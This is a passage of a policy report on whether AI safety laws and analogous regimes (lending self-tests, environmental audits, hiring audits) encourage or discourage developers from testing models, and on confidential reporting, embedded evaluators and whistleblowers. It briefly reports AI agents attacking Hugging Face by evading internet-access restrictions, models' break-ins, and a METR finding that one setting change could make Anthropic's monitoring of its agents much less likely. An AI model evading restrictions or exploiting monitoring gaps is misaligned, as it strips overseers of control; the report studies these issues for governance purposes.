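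SB 53 covers internal use more directly than the European rules do. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to send, though it might be breaking its own framework.

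The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, and a state office must agree to any unusual schedule for internal-use summaries.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | From January 2027 |
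| Duty to test | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | Only as promised in the company's framework | Only as promised in the company's framework |
| Who chooses the tests | The company, subject to AI Office review | The company | The company |
| Models used only internally | Generally outside the rules | Framework must cover them | Framework must cover them |
| Who sees the results | AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Public in summary; only officials for internal use | Public in summary; only officials for internal use |
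| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An earlier version of New York's law, which legislators passed in June 2025, went further. It would have made companies record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text, which never took effect.

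The amended law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but need not describe any tests, so the requirement is only a little like drug approval.

New York's office can also make rules. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements but does not mention additional tests. If the office required more detailed results without setting a minimum amount of testing, it could add to the incentive to test less.

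Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires an independent annual audit starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

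Such an audit could catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, which outsiders reading a system card may be unable to do. It is less likely to help with a test the company never promised. It may also make companies more cautious about what they promise, because an auditor will check every specific commitment.

### Incidents a company has not noticed

The state laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents, and this duty depends on what the company knows. California allows 15 days after the company discovers an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the company concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a formal conclusion. Both states require the framework to describe how the company identifies incidents, but neither sets a minimum for how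 thoroughly it must search its logs.

harmoniousdiscourse argues that California's law would not have required a report on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that the law counts as catastrophic. The nearest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. harmoniousdiscourse thinks this does not apply because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the relevant controls. This is debatable, since OpenAI had disabled its safety filters but not the restrictions on internet access that the agents evaded. Whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so is a separate question.

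The same category excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Without this exception, a company that tested its models for deception might have to report successful tests as incidents, which would give it a reason to run fewer.

### The federal government

No federal law requires AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a process for the government to review models for up to 30 days before release. According to harmoniousdiscourse, much of the framework will be classified and participation is optional. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore decline the review.

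An earlier order by President Biden, described by Kolt and colleagues, required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Until the government issued guidance on how to test, the order covered whatever relevant red-teaming a company had chosen to do. Companies therefore had a duty to disclose but no matching duty to test, a combination that can discourage testing in the economic models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

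Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. A House bill released in June 2026 would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

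Whether a power to block models would encourage testing would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the government could block a model because the developer had not shown it to be safe, the developer would have a strong reason to test, as a drug company does. If the government had to show that the model was unsafe, it would face the same problem as American chemical regulators, who needed evidence of danger before they could order the tests that would provide it.

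### Testing less without breaking the law

A company covered by California's law can reduce its testing by changing its framework. For example, it could remove a promise to test every new model for a certain dangerous ability. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification, although the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks. New York has the same rule.

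OpenAI made a change of this kind in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, when it removed persuasion from the risk categories its framework tracks. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. harmoniousdiscourse points out that to use this clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and remain more protective than the competitor. Under SB 53, a company could still make both changes if it published and explained them.

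In Europe it would be harder to stop testing for persuasion, because harmful manipulation is one of the four dangers in the code and a signatory cannot remove it by editing its framework. But signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk, and they can do less testing on a model they show is as safe as an earlier one. A developer that wanted to test less could rely heavily on this exception, and the AI Office would have to notice and object to prevent this.

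A company could also break its promise, and the American penalties might not deter it. Suppose a promised test has a 30 percent chance of finding a problem that would delay a release at a cost of $100 million. Skipping the test saves $30 million on average, so even a $1 million fine that was sure to be imposed would not change the decision. If the company had worldwide revenue of $10 billion, a European fine could reach $300 million, and a chance of just over one in ten of paying it would outweigh the savings. This comparison leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and the possibility that a plaintiff could use the broken promise in court.

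The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law had named the best evaluations in 2023, it would now require companies to run obsolete tests. But legislators can avoid this without letting companies choose which dangers to test for. The European code lists the dangers and requires current methods. Its success depends mainly on whether the AI Office can tell a good test from a poor one.

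### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required both testing and disclosure for software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias by race and sex every year, and must post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published results show a large disparity.

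In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Some may have used a covered tool and ignored the law. A job applicant who finds no audit cannot tell which of these is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

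The audits that employers posted were mostly favorable. Nearly all showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Hiring tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion could also explain the results. An employer that gets a bad result can conclude that its tool falls outside the law and publish nothing, so for that employer the mandate works much like voluntary disclosure.

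Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for the law had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

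New York's RAISE Act should make it easier to see who has to comply. It covers companies based on their revenue and the computing power they use for training, and they must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's new enforcement unit can treat a registered company's failure to publish a framework as a violation, but it will have much less to enforce if the company doesn't promise in its framework to test for a particular danger and reports no such test.

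## Making it safer for firms to find out

A government that cannot specify every worthwhile test can try to make a bad result less damaging to the firm that finds it. It can bar the result from being used in court, reduce the fine or let the firm report the result in confidence. A firm can also let outsiders do the testing. Most of these remedies give the public less information than a fully enforced duty to disclose would. They are worthwhile if they lead to enough extra testing and someone fixes the problems the tests find.

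### The self-testing privilege in fair lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. A lender can check its own branches by sending in testers, often pairs who pose as applicants with similar finances but differ in race. If staff treat the two differently, the lender has created evidence that a rejected applicant could use against it. In 1996 Congress made the results of such tests privileged, and the Federal Reserve (1997) wrote the rule that put the privilege into effect.

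The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the rule. Its *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* bars government agencies and applicants from obtaining a lender's self-test results for a case under the Act. If the test shows that discrimination probably occurred, the lender keeps this protection only if it corrects the problem. It must identify the policy or practice that likely caused the discrimination, determine how far the problem extends, and compensate any real applicant the test identified as a victim. It does not have to search old loan files for other victims.

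Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20 percent chance that one of its branches discriminates. The lender would pay 100 if someone proved it, and correcting the problem would cost 10. If the lender does not test, there is a 30 percent chance that someone will prove any discrimination, so not testing costs it 6 on average. If plaintiffs could use the test to prove their case, testing would cost an average of 22. With the privilege, the lender still pays for the correction, but suppose the chance of proof falls to 10 percent. Testing then costs an average of 4, which is less than the cost of not testing.

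In this example, the privilege gets the lender to test only because outsiders are likely enough to prove the discrimination themselves. If they would prove it only one time in ten without a test, not testing would cost the lender an average of 2. The correction alone would cost that much on average, so the lender would have no reason to test.

The public learns less about the results than it would under a duty to disclose, but the lender cannot hide that it tested. The method, scope and dates of a test are not privileged, so someone who sues can tell whether the lender never tested or kept the results private. If a court finds a violation, or the lender admits one, the results can be used to decide the penalty.

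A lender could abuse the privilege by publishing its good results and keeping the bad ones private. The rule limits this by removing the protection from any test whose results the lender discloses voluntarily or uses to defend itself. But a lender can still run several separate tests and publish only the best results. The scope of a test also generally determines how much the lender must correct, so a lender can limit its corrections by testing narrowly.

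The rule covers only tests that create new information. Statistical analysis of a lender's existing loan files is not privileged, although it may be a cheap way to find discrimination. Plaintiffs could analyze the same files, so protecting the analysis might deprive them of evidence that already exists. A similar privilege for AI developers would cover a new evaluation but not a search of old transcripts like the one in which Anthropic found its models' break-ins.

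### Reduced penalties for environmental audits

In 1995 the EPA began reducing fines for companies that find and report their own violations, and it revised the policy in 2000. A company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60 days. If the company meets all nine conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. The EPA reduces that part by 75 percent if the company meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic effort, such as an audit. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify, nor do those found through monitoring that the law already required.

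Oregon passed the first state law protecting environmental audits in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some of these laws make audit reports privileged. Others give companies immunity from certain penalties if they disclose and correct their violations, and some states offer both. A company must report a violation to receive immunity, but a privilege can keep the evidence from regulators and neighbors. The EPA opposed the privilege laws for this reason.

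*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyzes how to encourage a company both to look for violations and to correct them. A lower fine makes an audit less risky, but it can weaken the company's reason to obey the law. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a regulator could get both incentives right by basing the fine on how hard the company had looked. Because regulators usually cannot see this, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on how the company found the violation, whether it reported the violation itself, and what it did to correct it. The EPA's conditions use all three.

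### Whether audits and compliance rose

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the EPA's policy to disclose possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, according to the agency. This does not show that they audited more, because some would have found the same problems anyway and only gained a reason to report them.

A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers and found no significant difference in how much they audited between states with and without audit laws. Companies may already have had strong enough reasons to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90 percent of the companies that audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

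The threat of inspection also influenced who reported. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities that disclosed violations under the EPA's policy with others that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The first finding fits the lending example, in which protection encourages testing only when outsiders might discover the problem themselves.

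Many of the reported violations were small. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared cases reported under the EPA's policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported cases more often involved paperwork than emissions. Companies may have used the policy to clear up minor problems while leaving more serious ones unexamined or unreported, but they may also have had few serious problems left to find.

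Facilities that disclose their own violations can also be less likely to face an inspection later. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) found this pattern in hazardous waste data, and the benefit was larger for facilities with poor records. Stafford concluded that a facility might disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement, for instance by reporting something minor.

The evidence on compliance is more favorable but mixed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported violations. Those companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seemed justified on average. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. It found that companies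 were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had poor records.

In *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) measured audits directly at manufacturing facilities in Michigan. They found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, and that audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. The first result is consistent with strategic ignorance, but it could also be that badly managed facilities neglect both audits and the law.

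None of these studies assigned protection at random, and companies that volunteer to report may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot measure. The studies provide better evidence that companies accept leniency than that leniency makes them look harder for problems. The incentive is strongest when inspectors might catch the company anyway, so a safe harbor for AI testing would probably do little if nobody else were likely to find the danger.

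### Reporting in confidence

A company may be willing to tell a regulator, or people who can defend against a danger, something it does not want its competitors to know. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped the people who had to repair the software, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic had built. Ding (2026) models a laboratory in this position in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

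The laboratory has verifiable evidence from an evaluation that its system has a dangerous ability. It can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt both the laboratory and its competitor. The warning contains no details of the laboratory's progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the competitor may infer that it is falling behind. The competitor then decides whether to speed up its research, and doing so would make an accident more likely. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more if the competitor speeds up, so it is more likely to stay silent.

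In Ding's numerical example, evaluations find danger in 20 percent of projects, and 70 percent of those projects are advanced. The competitor gains from accelerating after a warning only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the laboratory issuing it is advanced. If the competitor always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that fewer than 60 percent of warnings would come from them. In equilibrium, the competitor accelerates after 60.6 percent of warnings, and 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of other laboratories with such evidence.

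Suppose the laboratory can also report to defenders in confidence. Fewer defenders hear a confidential report, so it does less to prevent an accident and is worth 0.25 less to the laboratory than a public one. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the competitor accelerates, so it will publish only if the chance of acceleration is at most 0.25 / 3, or 8.3 percent. If the chance were higher, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the competitor would have no reason to accelerate. The chance of acceleration after a public warning therefore falls from 60.6 to 8.3 percent.

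Without any warnings, the chance of an accident in this example is 3.6 percent. Public warnings alone lower it by 0.024 percentage points, and public warnings combined with the confidential channel lower it by 0.159 points. About four-fifths of that larger reduction comes from the public warnings, which are more common and provoke the competitor less when the channel exists, and the rest from the confidential reports. These figures illustrate how the model works and do not estimate real risks. They also assume that the competitor never learns of a confidential report.

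A government could instead reward laboratories for issuing warnings, either with money or with a safe harbor that reduces their legal penalties. Rewards also lead advanced laboratories to issue more warnings, and the competitor responds by accelerating more often.

| Reward for reporting | Confidential channel | Chance of acceleration after a public warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
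|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | No | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | No | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 3.25 | Yes | 8.3% | −0.159 |
| 6.25 | No | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a confidential channel, a moderate reward works best, and a large one makes an accident more likely than it would be if nobody could issue a warning. Counting warnings alone would not reveal this, because their number keeps rising with the reward.

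The model takes the evidence as given, so it does not explain why a laboratory would run the evaluation. Ding leaves that choice to other research, but the example's figures can show how it might depend on the reporting rule. A laboratory's cost of checking and preparing a report varies from 0 to 12 and averages 6. The table shows what finding danger is worth to the laboratory on average, compared with not having tested, if the reward stays at 3.25.

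| Rule | Average value to the laboratory of finding danger |
|---|---|
| It may stay silent or publish | 0.28 |
| It may stay silent, publish or report in confidence | 0.60 |
| It must publish | −4.40 |
| It must report, but only in confidence | −2.25 |

A laboratory that is allowed to stay silent never loses by finding danger, and the confidential channel roughly doubles its gain. If the laboratory must publish, its competitor always speeds up, so the laboratory would rather not know. Compulsory confidential reporting roughly halves the loss from finding danger but does not remove it, because the laboratory still has to pay for the report. A government that wanted the evidence would have to cover more of that cost or require the test.

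Confidential reporting can leave customers and the public unaware of a danger for as long as the recipients keep it secret. A company could also report confidentially to win regulators' goodwill while telling customers that its product is safe. If the recipients cannot make the company act, they may know about the problem without getting it fixed. As one safeguard, an oversight body or outside evaluator could keep a compulsory, confidential log of evaluations. Ding suggests comparing such a log with public warnings to see which findings companies withhold.

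### Testers inside the company

Letting outside testers choose the tests could reduce strategic ignorance, because they have less to lose from a bad result than the developer. But their early work with AI companies did little to inform the public. METR said its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. It ran them under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to share its findings outside the companies.

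*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in its offices. These evaluators could find problems that a remote tester would miss. For example, the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company found that changing a single software setting could cause Anthropic to misclassify its AI agents' activity and become much less likely to monitor them. METR said the flaw would be hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

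Outside investigators may not get enough access even when they work on site. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face but could not query the model involved. They also had so much material to examine that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on them, and whether models behave as intended. Developers would give evaluators any additional information they asked for, or tell them the specific reason for refusing. Ordinarily, nobody outside a company learns that it decided against a test, but an evaluator whose request was refused would know, and could publish the refusal if its agreement with the developer allowed it.

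Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators might discover improprieties that a developer does not want published. A court might also order the evaluators to hand over their records, as one ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, these risks could discourage developers from taking part, since only those that agree to be assessed face them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risks, but they suggest ways to limit them, such as redactions, nondisclosure agreements and a chance to respond to findings.

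Another of their options is an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. An assessment would be safer for the developer because it could conceal bad news. In the earlier example of a product that is safe with probability 0.8, being able to conceal bad news raised the value of a test from 0 to 16. An exit clause would encourage developers to let evaluators in, but the public would see mostly the assessments that went well. METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026 included a "silent exit option," which means outsiders cannot tell whether an absent company withdrew or never took part.

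### Who controls what the testers publish

Six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October 2026. They have company equipment and can use Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants the evaluators to see material too sensitive to publish and to share their reasoned conclusions about the risks.

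Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR may publish those conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information. In METR's review of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information, so readers could at least know when the evidence was incomplete.

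OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Agreeing the scope gives OpenAI some influence over which dangers the evaluators examine, so an honest report that covers the whole scope could still leave out the area that most worries OpenAI's staff. A delay also matters if it means a warning is published after a model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

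No law requires either company to keep these evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them.

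Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. The two have similar access, but bank supervisors have more authority because a bank cannot dismiss them. American law also makes some senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised, which limits their incentive to please a future employer.

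Gyges's objection is strongest when a developer wants to avoid bad news, since it could narrow the evaluators' access or decline to renew it. The objection is weaker when the developer wants scrutiny, and METR has already published criticism of Anthropic's methods. Ending an announced arrangement would also attract attention, so a developer might prefer to keep the evaluators and refuse some of their requests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. They also want the most serious concerns to go to a government body if other means fail. Without that step, everyone who receives a warning has some stake in the company.

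### Employees who report what they know

Employees can give outsiders information without the company's permission. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling certain authorities or managers that they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. The European Union's whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

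These protections make it harder to conceal a bad result, but they help only if someone inside the company knows about one. They may also make a company more reluctant to test. If an employee is likely to reveal a hidden result, the company faces much the same choice as the firm in the inspection model, which could avoid the risk of a fine by not testing. Managers could also limit who sees a result, which would reduce the chance of a report but also keep the result from employees who could fix the problem.

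An employee can know that the company chose not to run a test, even though nobody knows what the test would have found. For example, an engineer might propose a cheap biology test and see a manager reject it. If the company had promised that test in its safety framework, the engineer could report a violation of SB 53. Otherwise, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that there was a specific and substantial danger, which may be hard to establish without the test. Protecting employees who report that their company has refused to investigate a serious risk would cover more of these cases, but an agency would then have to decide which refusals were unreasonable.
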